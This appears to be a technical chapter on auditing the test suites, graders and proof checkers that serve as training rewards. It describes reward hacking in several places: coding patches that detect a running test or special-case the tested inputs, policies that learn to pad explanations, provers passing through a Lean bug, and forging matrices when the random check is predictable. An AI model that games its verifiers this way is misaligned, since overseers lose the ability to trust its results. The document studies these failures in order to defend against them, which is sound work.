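When a test suite supplies rewards, it is a verifier, and its mutation score measures how well it rejects slightly wrong programs. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) applies mutation testing to benchmarks for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It avoids equivalent mutants by counting only planted faults that some test suite has exposed. According to Abrich, the official checker for KernelBench, one such benchmark, missed 16.9% of these faults.

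### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Mutation testing assumes that a faulty program is usually close to a correct one (the competent programmer hypothesis) and that tests which detect simple faults will also detect more complex ones (the coupling effect).

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared test suites with and without a single test that exposes it. If adding this test also kills more mutants, the fault is coupled to those mutants. This was true of 73% of the faults. Better mutation operators might have covered 32 of the other 95, but the researchers could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63.

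Even for coupled faults, the mutation score is not very sensitive. When the added test ran no new lines of code, it killed only two more mutants on average. A test suite can therefore miss a serious fault and still score nearly as high as one that catches it.

Evidence from industry is also favourable. Google shows developers surviving mutants during code review. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of this practice. Developers who saw mutants wrote more tests, and fewer mutants survived in their later changes. The researchers also examined the code changes that had introduced high-priority faults and found that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests written for the eventual fix would kill, though a developer might still have ignored the report.

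Other studies found a weaker link between mutants and real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) found that only about half of 144 real faults had a strongly coupled mutant, and that about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to any fault. Real faults are also often larger than mutants. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies in which more than half of the real faults involved more than two places in the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic or logic errors and too few algorithmic ones.

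### Faults that training selects

A language model trained on human code starts out as something like a competent programmer. Most of the wrong programs Zhang found in the MBPP experiment look like honest attempts, and mutants should represent many of those reasonably well.

Training can also favour programs that fit the tests without being close to any correct solution. Suppose the prime counter's tests use the limits 10, 19, 20 and 1,000, and together kill every mutant. A program that stores those four answers and returns 0 for every other limit passes all the tests. The program is far from correct, so the competent programmer hypothesis fails. The coupling effect fails too, because the tests catch every simple fault but miss the very large one in this program.

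A verifier can therefore have a perfect mutation score and still contain an obvious exploit. The score is still useful, because a verifier that misses simple mistakes will reward them, but an auditor also needs to test the verifier on wrong outputs that resemble what a policy might learn to produce.

Language models can supply some of the faulty programs needed to test a verifier. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asks for faulty programs that those tests would miss. A much larger test suite then checks whether the programs are wrong.

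The reward can also depend on mutants. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the policy writes a patch and tests for it, and earns a bonus when its tests reject faulty programs, including mutants of the patch. The bonus is small enough that every correct rollout earns more than every incorrect one. This limit matters because even good tests for a wrong patch may only confirm its wrong behaviour, and they would still reject mutants of it.

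### Postconditions and frame conditions

An agent that works in someone's email or payment app can complete its task and also change something it should have left alone. Program specifications have a separate requirement for each part of this behavior. The postcondition must be true when the task is finished, and the frame condition is that nothing changes except what the task requires.

Let $s(r)$ be the content of record $r$ before a run and $s'(r)$ its content afterwards, with a record that does not exist counted as empty. If $C$ is the set of records that the task asks the agent to create, edit or delete, the frame condition is

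$$s'(r)=s(r)\quad\text{for every } r\notin C.$$

In the work-dinner task, the postcondition is that each colleague who has not paid has received a request for the right amount. The frame condition rules out a second request to the same person and any other payment, message or edit. The frame condition is hard to write down in full because far more things should stay the same than should change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. Hoffman's point that a program can print the right sum and also delete a file illustrates the same difficulty.

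Abrich used mutation testing to test how well two benchmarks check each condition. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and the audit covered 48 of its tasks, three versions of each of 16 templates. WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business platform, and the audit covered 39 of its tasks, from 13 templates. Abrich took the correct run for each task, edited it by hand and executed the result. For the unrequested changes, a separate check inspected the saved data before the verifier scored the run. This was necessary because repeating an action often changes nothing, which makes the edit harmless, like an equivalent mutant.

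Both verifiers checked the postcondition well. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work. The other nine turned out to be correct, because the field Abrich left out already contained the requested value. The verifiers also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with another amount or recipient.

The verifier was worse at checking the frame condition. When Abrich repeated the last action in each AppWorld run, 39 of the 48 runs passed. In 33 of these, the separate check found no added change from the repetition. The other six created duplicates and came from two templates, the work dinner and a task that adds songs to a queue. In WorkArena, Abrich filled in one field that the task did not mention, and the verifier passed all 36 runs that had a valid comparison.

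### How a count closes the gap

AppWorld's payment tests identify each new request by its receiver and amount. Two identical requests to colleague C share an entry, so the tests in effect compare sets, and

$$\{A,B,C,C\}=\{A,B,C\}.$$

Abrich added an assertion that the number of new requests must equal the number of colleagues who still owe money. If all three expected requests are present and there are three in total, each must occur exactly once. With one such assertion for each of the two templates, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

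The repaired tests also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent added songs to the queue but also started playing music, which nobody had requested. A count of songs cannot detect this, so the repair checks only one part of the frame condition.

WorkArena already checks for extra fields, but it stores the result in the web page, so the result is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. Grading after every step caught some of the extra fields but still gave full reward in all eight runs that filled in a text field, or a field that links to another record, just before submitting. When Abrich stored the result outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

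These counts do not estimate how common such gaps are. Abrich chose the edits after reading the verifiers' code, and the 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two kinds of form. Hand-planted faults may also be unrepresentative. Andrews (2005) found that they seemed harder to detect than real faults, while mutants made by a tool were similar to real ones. But Abrich cites another audit with the same pattern, in which Sun altered the saved results of tasks from three agent benchmarks. The official graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all changes outside the task.

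### Negative side effects

Because a run with a duplicate payment request earns the same reward as a correct one, training doesn't directly change how often the policy sends duplicates. But an agent that can't tell whether a request went through may try again, and if retrying sometimes saves a run that would have failed, training will reward retrying, which could make duplicates more common.

Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, Abrich found 29 that sent the same request twice. All 29 failed the benchmark, so none received an undeserved pass, and none of their tasks came from the two affected templates. Nobody has yet tested whether training a policy makes duplicates more common.

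AI safety researchers call this kind of problem "negative side effects". In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase because its objective mentions only the box it has to move, which implicitly treats the vase as unimportant. AppWorld's tests leave out the number of requests in the same way.

One proposed solution subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

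$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,d(s',b).$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how much the final state differs from $b$, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) based the penalty on how many states the agent can no longer reach. Turner and colleagues (2019) based it on changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

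These measures are meant for situations in which nobody can list all the acceptable changes. AppWorld has a reference solution, and that solution's end state is a better baseline than inaction, because comparing with inaction would also penalise the payment requests the user wanted. Comparing the whole end state with the reference could replace a separate assertion for each template. The comparison would have to ignore details that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

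A language model is not yet a good substitute for such a check. In one evaluation that Abrich cites, the judge that was best at spotting side effects identified only 24.1% of the runs that had them.

### Attacks on coding tasks

Rajan looked mainly for patches that pass the tests without doing the requested work, though coding agents can also break working features. Rajan used the attacks described in the previous section instead of making mutants. In those attacks, wrong patches passed on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and on 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The patches typically handled only the inputs in the tests or behaved differently when they detected that a test was running.

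Some later papers quote a rate of about 28.5% from the first version of the audit, in June 2026, in which 14 of the 49 tasks seemed to accept a wrong patch. For the November version, Rajan compared every passing patch with the reference solution. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that had passed were the reference solution or trivial rewordings of it, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

Like an equivalent mutant, an attacker's patch that matches the reference solution looks like evidence of a gap in the tests but contains no fault. It is easy to mistake such patches for exploits when the attacker has not seen the reference. In that condition, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches (31%) matched it. When the attacker could see part of the reference and was told to avoid it, 6 of 141 (4%) did. Many bugs have one short fix, and an attacker looking for the easiest way to pass the tests may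 find it.

The rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, and on 35 different tasks in total. Each run therefore succeeded on about four fifths of those 35, and more runs would probably have added to the total. All 49 tasks come from two Python projects, so neither percentage describes the whole benchmark.

Attacking the tests shows what they permit, which can be much worse than what models normally submit. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan found wrong patches that passed on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, a strict review confirmed that 12, or 0.9%, were wrong. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second a share of patches, and both are lower bounds. The models had not been training against these tests, so 0.9% is a poor guide to what a policy would do after many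 thousands of training updates against them.

### When repairs need testing too

As the previous section mentioned, most of the repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. For example, one used the wrong import path, and another required the opposite of the documented behavior. A verifier that included such tests would reject correct patches along with wrong ones.

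A second model judged whether each new test blocked the wrong patch it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running each test twice, once on the reference patch and once on the wrong one. The judge was right in 31 cases, about half, where the test passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch. Another 14 tests failed on the reference, and 16 passed on both patches and so blocked nothing.

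Mutation also finds some gaps that attacks miss. For 40 of the scientific benchmark's tasks that the attacking agent had failed, Rajan corrupted the reference solution's outputs in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs among the resulting 780 mutants. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table whose other important entries were missing. The attacking agent had finished its attempts at four of these five tasks, and all four attempts had failed.

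The difference arises because an attacker looks for shortcuts that avoid the work, while mutation tries many small errors whether or not they save effort. A loose tolerance may not offer a useful shortcut, but it can still fail to reward a policy for becoming more accurate, as happened in the arithmetic experiments that accepted near misses.

### Training against verifiers with known faults

Neither audit measured how the gaps it found would affect a policy during training. This is difficult to measure in most tasks because researchers have no perfect verifier for comparison. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task for which they could compute the intended reward exactly.

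In this task, rules decide whether to allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data, and there are 124,416 possible cases. The model is given a case, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A program can find every minimal reason by checking all possibilities.

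Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. Apart from penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision, the exact reward is

$$r^*=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its recall was 1, its precision 0.375 and its reward 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it a reward of 1.00, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient explanation insufficient.

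The researchers made seven faulty verifiers and audited each one before using it, with explanations whose true reward they knew. These included precise explanations, incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half:

$$s=P\big(\tilde r(\text{worse})>\tilde r(\text{better})\big)+\tfrac12P\big(\tilde r(\text{worse})=\tilde r(\text{better})\big).$$

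They also measured the average gap $\tilde r-r^*$. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive, meaning it scores explanations too highly, and pessimistic if the gap is negative.

They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier and used the exact reward to score each trained model on 96 cases from rule sets not used in its training. Before training, the model scored 0.731. Where a table row lists two scores, they come from two random seeds.

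| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the reason is sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
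| Uses a language model to find cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Training with the two verifiers that ignored precision led the model to pad its explanations. With the sufficiency check, the verifier's own score on the held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

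### A missing rule

The verifier that lacked a rule is a version of the out-of-date oracle. For one set of rules, deleting the most influential rule changed the decision in 10.1% of all cases, or about 12,600. An auditor without the full rules could not notice this. Yet training with an incomplete set did no measurable harm, even though the verifier's scores were far below the true ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues explain this by saying that the missing rule made the scores too low but seldom changed which explanation scored higher. An error that lowers every score in a group equally cancels out when those scores are compared.

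This result may depend on the task. The model already had each decision and only had to explain it. If the model had to choose between allowing and blocking, a verifier with a missing rule could reward the wrong choice over the right one in thousands of cases.

### What the audit predicted

The audit correctly identified several verifiers that would do little harm. One was a language model judge that scored explanations too highly early in training, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. Its selection error in the audit was low, and the policy trained with it scored 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 under the exact reward. The researchers trained only one policy with this judge.

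To predict the size of the damage, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied the selection error $s$ by $u$, the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differed:

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u.$$

Damage is the average true score under the exact reward minus the average true score under the faulty verifier. The best-fitting $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For one run with the sufficiency check, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. For the verifier that checked only the decision, the formula gives 0.07, less than half the actual damage of 0.16.

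The formula was fitted to runs that had already finished, because the audit that supplied these values of $s$ came after the training. It also makes optimistic errors look worse than the raw scores do. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% noise had almost the same selection error, and the policy trained with the noisy one had a slightly lower true score. The recall-only verifier appears more harmful in the formula because only half of its training steps had any effect.

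### What failed to replicate

The researchers repeated the experiments with different training software and varied the model and several settings. The same kinds of failure mostly recurred. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten replication settings, and in seven the loss was more than twice its standard error. In all ten, the policy trained with the check cited more features than the policy trained with the exact reward.

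The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In the first replication, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency check, but the researchers observed 0.084. For the check on the decision alone, it predicted 0.389 and they observed 0.033. They tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and the model's numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference.

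Optimistic errors still did 3.2 times as much damage as pessimistic ones per unit of $su$. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction is fairly well supported but the size is uncertain. The replication gives a clearer contrast between the two verifiers with similar selection errors. Ignoring precision led to a loss of 0.122, while 15% noise led to a loss of only 0.018.

An attempt to train on 14 real access-control policies was inconclusive. The audit gave similar readings there, but the task was so easy that even the exact reward provided no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps. In a separate test, the model that had learned to pad kept doing so on five of the real policies it had never seen. It had the highest average score of the six models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error. Under this formula, padding lowers the score only slightly when most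 of the features matter anyway. The reward is exact in that a program can compute it without error, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give precision.

### What an audit can establish before training

An audit can prove that a verifier has a gap by finding one wrong output that passes. The team can then repair the verifier and keep that output as a permanent test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends doing this before every training run, along with comparing a permissive verifier with a stricter one. It also found that realistic verifier bugs tend to produce whole regions of false accepts, which simple search methods can find and exploit.

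Failing to find a gap is weaker evidence. If an auditor checks 3,000 random outputs of a policy and finds no false accepts, the false-accept rate is probably below 0.1%. An error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would escape such an audit about three times in four. A training run as long as those in the arithmetic experiments has 128,000 rollouts, so that error would occur about 13 times even if the policy's behaviour never changed. That may be too few for training to reinforce the error, but it depends on how quickly the policy learns the real task, which the audit does not measure.

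The results also depend on what the auditor thought to try. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their audit, and the policy did learn to pad. With only precise and incomplete explanations, the sufficiency check would probably have looked much better. Abrich tested only one kind of unrequested change in AppWorld.

Audits can also contain faults. Rajan found that some repair tests had used the wrong versions of the patches because a later run had overwritten a file. Abrich had to withdraw nine supposed false accepts after finding that the audit software had changed the value the verifier expected. In both cases the software reported no error.

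Even a sound audit of the verifier can miss problems elsewhere in the training setup. Arunkumar and colleagues did not limit the size of each update in an early version of their experiments, and the true score fell to 0.083 after training with 15% noise. With a limit and some other changes to the settings, the score was 0.678 at the same noise level. One early run collapsed to 0.401 even with the exact reward, which has no verifier error.

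A real gap doesn't always lead to a worse policy, either. Zhang's audit of MBPP's tests predicted how much wrong code would earn reward, but the policies trained on those tests ended up about as capable as the others. No one has run the corresponding experiment for side effects. Abrich proposes training one policy on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with the same amount of computing, and counting the duplicates each produces.

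## Program checkers and formal proofs

Even if an audit finds no gap in a verifier, a policy may find one later. For some tasks, a mathematical proof can show that the check will almost certainly reject any wrong output, whatever produced it. The guarantee applies equally to a programmer's honest mistake and to an output that training has selected for passing the check. Of all the ideas in oracle research, this one should therefore need the least change when an oracle is used as a reward.

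### Checking a result without recomputing it

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a program checker. Suppose a program $P$ is meant to compute a function $f$. The checker takes an input $x$ and the answer $P(x)$, may run $P$ on other inputs, and then accepts or rejects. For every program $P$, every input $x$ and any $k$ the user chooses, it must meet two conditions:

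- If $P$ is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x)$ is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.

These probabilities come only from the checker's own random choices. An audit gives an average false-accept rate, but the second condition limits the rate for each wrong answer, so a policy gains nothing by switching from one wrong answer to another.

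Blum also required the checker's running time to grow more slowly than the program's, as Namjoshi and Zuck explain in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. This requirement stops the checker from computing $f$ again and forces it to work differently from the program, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

### Freivalds' test

The best-known example is older than the definition. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for whether $AB=C$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are square matrices with $n$ rows. The test picks a column of zeros and ones, $r$, at random and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Take

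$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ is too high by one. There are four possible choices of $r$, all equally likely.

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
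| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

One trial misses this error half the time, and no wrong product does better than that. Rao (2023) gives the proof in *Lecture 13*. Let $D=AB-C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some non-zero entry $d_{ij}$. The test accepts only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

$$(Dr)_i=d_{ij}r_j+\sum_{k\neq j}d_{ik}r_k.$$

Suppose the test has picked every entry of $r$ except $r_j$. The sum on the right is then fixed, and changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_{ij}$, which is not zero. So at most one of the two values can make the total zero, and each has probability one half.

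Each further trial with a new $r$ at least halves the chance of accepting a wrong product, so a wrong product passes 20 trials with probability at most one in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the usual method of multiplying them. The arithmetic experiments described earlier had 128,000 rollouts. If every rollout in a run of that length were a wrong product, we would expect at most about 0.12 false accepts.

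The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the test has to allow small differences, and that tolerance can let errors through, as it did in one of the answer checkers Xin audited.

### If the policy can predict the random choice

The proof requires the matrix $C$ to be fixed before the test draws $r$. Otherwise, $C$ could depend on $r$, and the two values of $r_j$ would no longer be equally likely for a given $C$.

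Suppose a policy knows that the test will use $r=(1,1)$. It can compute $A(Br)=(41,93)$ without multiplying the matrices, then submit

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}41&0\\93&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This passes every time, although all four entries are wrong. More trials don't help much if the policy knows all the vectors in advance. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and the policy knows the 20 vectors, it can usually pass with a matrix in which 980 columns contain only zeros.

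The policy may be able to exploit the test without seeing the vector. If a verifier reuses one random vector throughout training, about half of its entries are zero, and the test never reads the corresponding columns of $C$. A policy that happens to leave out some of those columns still earns the full reward, so training doesn't correct the omission. Drawing a fresh vector for each rollout makes the verifier's error random again instead of systematic, and further trials make it as small as the trainers want.

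Software that has to respond quickly may not have time to generate random numbers during the check. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest that a checker could prepare and store them beforehand. That is reasonable when the program under test hasn't been optimized to pass the check. A coding agent in training might be able to read the stored numbers, so the training team would have to block its access to them and use each set only once.

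### Programs that test and correct themselves

Freivalds' test checks one answer. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the idea to whole programs, and Warmbrand (2003) explains their method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. A self-tester calls a program on random inputs to estimate how often it is wrong, without using a second program or a table of answers. If the program is mostly right, a self-corrector then uses it to get the right answer on any particular input.

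The simplest example is a program $P$ that finds the remainder when a whole number is divided by $R$. The self-tester checks two relations, with all sums of remainders taken modulo $R$:

$$P(x_1+x_2)=P(x_1)+P(x_2),\qquad P(z+1)=P(z)+1.$$

These are metamorphic relations. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the addition relation but fails the second, because 0 does not equal 0 + 1. Only a correct program satisfies both relations everywhere. Setting $x_1=x_2=0$ in the addition relation gives $P(0)=2P(0)$, so $P(0)=0$, and applying the second relation repeatedly from there determines every other value.

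This argument is not quite enough, because a tester can only sample the inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that satisfies the relations on nearly all random inputs is correct on nearly all inputs. For multiplication modulo $R$, their self-tester passes a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails a program that is wrong on at least one in 16. A program with an error rate between those two may pass or fail. To give the right verdict with 99.9% probability, the self-tester needs about 9,550 rounds of the addition test and 265 of the other test.

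Ordinary metamorphic testing has no such theorem, and testers have no general way to tell when they have enough relations to rule out a program like sin(5*x*). The self-tester's theorem applies to any program that behaves the same way during the test as afterwards, so it does not need the competent programmer hypothesis.

"Correct on nearly all inputs" still leaves room for a program that fails on the one input somebody cares about. To correct such a failure, the self-corrector splits the input at random. Suppose $P$ gives the wrong remainder for 100 divided by 7, but is right on at least four fifths of the numbers below 700:

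1. The corrector picks a random number below 700, say 437.
2. It finds the number that must be added to reach 100, starting again from 0 after 699. Here that is 363.
3. It asks $P$ for both remainders, which should be 3 and 6.
4. It adds them and takes the remainder of the total, 9, which gives the correct answer, 2.

Each of the two numbers is equally likely to be any number below 700, so $P$ is wrong about each with probability at most one fifth. In each round, both answers are therefore right with probability at least three fifths. Over 101 rounds, the most common result is correct with probability at least about 98%.

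The self-corrector takes a majority vote, but it avoids the shared failures on difficult inputs that Eckhardt and Lee described because it runs the program on random inputs rather than on the difficult input itself. A program that is right on most inputs will therefore be right in most rounds.

The method works only for functions whose value at one input can be computed from their values at random inputs, such as integer multiplication, modular exponentiation, and polynomial multiplication over a finite field. Most programming tasks lack this property. For example, there is no obvious way to find out whether a patch fixes one bug by asking about other, randomly chosen bugs.

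Self-testing also fails if the program can recognise a test, as some of the patches in Rajan's experiments did. Such a program could pass the self-test and then give wrong answers in use, so the trainers have to run it where it can't detect the test or remember earlier questions.

### Answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm returns extra information, called a witness or certificate, that makes its answer easy to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues describe the witness in *Certifying Algorithms* as an easily verified proof that a bug has not affected this particular output. If a program reports that 4,294,967,297 is not prime, the factors 641 and 6,700,417 are a witness that can be checked with one multiplication.

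Namjoshi and Zuck define the check as a function $V(x,y,w)$ of the input, the output and the witness. It must be sound:

$$V(x,y,w)=\text{true}\;\Rightarrow\; y \text{ is a correct output for } x.$$

This has to hold for every possible $w$, so a policy cannot get a false accept by searching for a clever witness. The check can also be deterministic, so the policy has no random choices to predict. The check will reject a correct answer with a faulty witness, but a policy can usually learn to avoid such false rejects.

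A sorting program that always returns an empty list can pass a metamorphic relation such as the shuffling test, but the checker for a certifying program would reject it. A certifying program that sorts 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30 must also output each number's original position, here 2, 3 and 1. The checker confirms that the output is in order, that the list of positions uses each position exactly once, and that each number matches the input number at its listed position. The same small checker works for every sorting program, and Namjoshi and Zuck formally verified their checker.

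Certifying algorithms became popular partly because ordinary testing had failed. A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without lines crossing. The planarity test in LEDA, a widely used software library, contained an error that people discovered only after years of intensive use, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*. A certifying version returns a drawing without crossings if the graph is planar. Every non-planar graph contains at least one of two small patterns, so if the graph isn't planar, the program points to one of them in the graph.

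Producing witnesses can also take much less work than proving the whole program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two ways of checking a 1,000-line stage of the LLVM compiler. Proving it correct for all inputs took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of expert work, while making it output a witness each time it ran took 200 extra lines of code and three weeks.

For some answers, nobody knows how to produce a short witness. For the prime counter, a list of all the primes below eight billion shows that the count is not too high, but not that the list is complete. Adding a factor for every other number would complete the proof, but the certificate would then have billions of entries.

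### Formal proof as a reward

A mathematical proof is itself a witness that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. The user writes a statement in Lean's formal language, and a person or model supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. In training, the reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning with Lean as its verifier.

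Srivastava and Aggarwal argue, in an earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi cite, that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is close to true for the proof checker's kernel alone, but a training system also includes the software that passes proofs to the kernel and reports the result, and somebody has to write the statements to be proved.

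*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a failure in the software around Lean's kernel. Lean's `apply?` command looks for a known result that would finish a step. In versions before 4.20.0, it could fill the gap with a placeholder and give no warning. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel and reported no errors. At least three of the proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had appeared to pass this way.

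The paper prints two of these proofs. Both use Lean's type for the sizes of infinite sets, which neither problem needs but which helps trigger the bug. This suggests that the model had learned the trick during training, although two examples are too few to confirm it.

Other loopholes come from how trainers set up the task. If a file declares a claim as an axiom, a model can prove the claim by citing the axiom. Benchmark files often mark a missing proof with the word `sorry`, which has much the same effect if later code can refer to the unproved theorem. The Lean community has released a stricter checker, comparator, that allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects some unsafe commands.

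### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to the original problem, so it cannot detect a mistranslation.

One example comes from an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 problems in combinatorics. The problem concerns an endless, repeating string of the letters *a* and *b*. It supposes that $N$ is the string's shortest period, the smallest number of places by which the string can shift and still match itself, and that $N>2^n$ for a positive whole number $n$. The solver has to prove that the string contains at least $n$ short words with a certain property. The translator expressed "shortest" as follows:

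$$\text{for every } N'<N,\ \text{the string does not have period } N'.$$

This includes $N'=0$. Every string matches itself after a shift of zero places, so the condition is false for every string. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A model proved the theorem in a few lines by pointing out the contradiction, without mentioning the words. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. Replacing the condition with $0<N'<N$ corrects the statement, and CombiBench has since fixed the problem.

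Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors on a larger scale by running automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with mechanical proof of a defect. Some of these statements had a counterexample, and others had contradictory hypotheses. Half of the 398 were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

Most of the findings in the larger figure are warnings about expressions that could behave unexpectedly, so the figure is not a count of wrong problems. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 when the numbers are natural numbers. Whether that matters depends on the problem. The 13 versions also overlap heavily, so one defect can appear several times.

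The automatic checks miss statements that are consistent and true but easier than the original. One version of an Olympiad problem includes the inequality to be proved but omits the second half of the question, which is to find when the two sides are equal. Language models can look for such omissions, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, the two main models found about 90% of the errors, but only 24% to 30% of their reports were correct.

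Errors in formal statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nor Kimina-Prover-8B had solved any of them, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

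In training, an impossible statement should do little harm on its own, since every attempt fails. It becomes dangerous if the surrounding software also has a loophole, because only attempts that exploit the loophole can pass, and GRPO strongly reinforces a rare pass. If a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, a model can be rewarded for a valid but pointless proof. The habit of looking for contradictions probably spreads less than the planted triggers did, because it isn't rewarded when the statement is sound. These effects remain predictions, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran no training experiments.

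A strong prover can help find errors in formal statements. In 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial, and the formal statement turned out to be weaker than what Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then. Before training, a team could have a prover try to derive a contradiction from each statement's hypotheses, then have a person check any statement with a suspiciously short proof.

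If the model also writes the formal statement, the translation problem returns with every new answer. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for one system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, so about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong. A policy that writes its own statements could also choose ones that are easy to prove. The trainers should set the statement before the policy begins and reject any proof that changes it.

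### Which agent tasks allow such checks

A checker can give a guarantee about a task's results if someone can state exactly what counts as correct, and if confirming a result is much easier than producing it.

| Task | What a check can guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices exactly | The product is right, with any chosen probability below 1 | Nothing about the product itself |
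| Build a timetable | It meets every listed constraint | Whether the list is complete |
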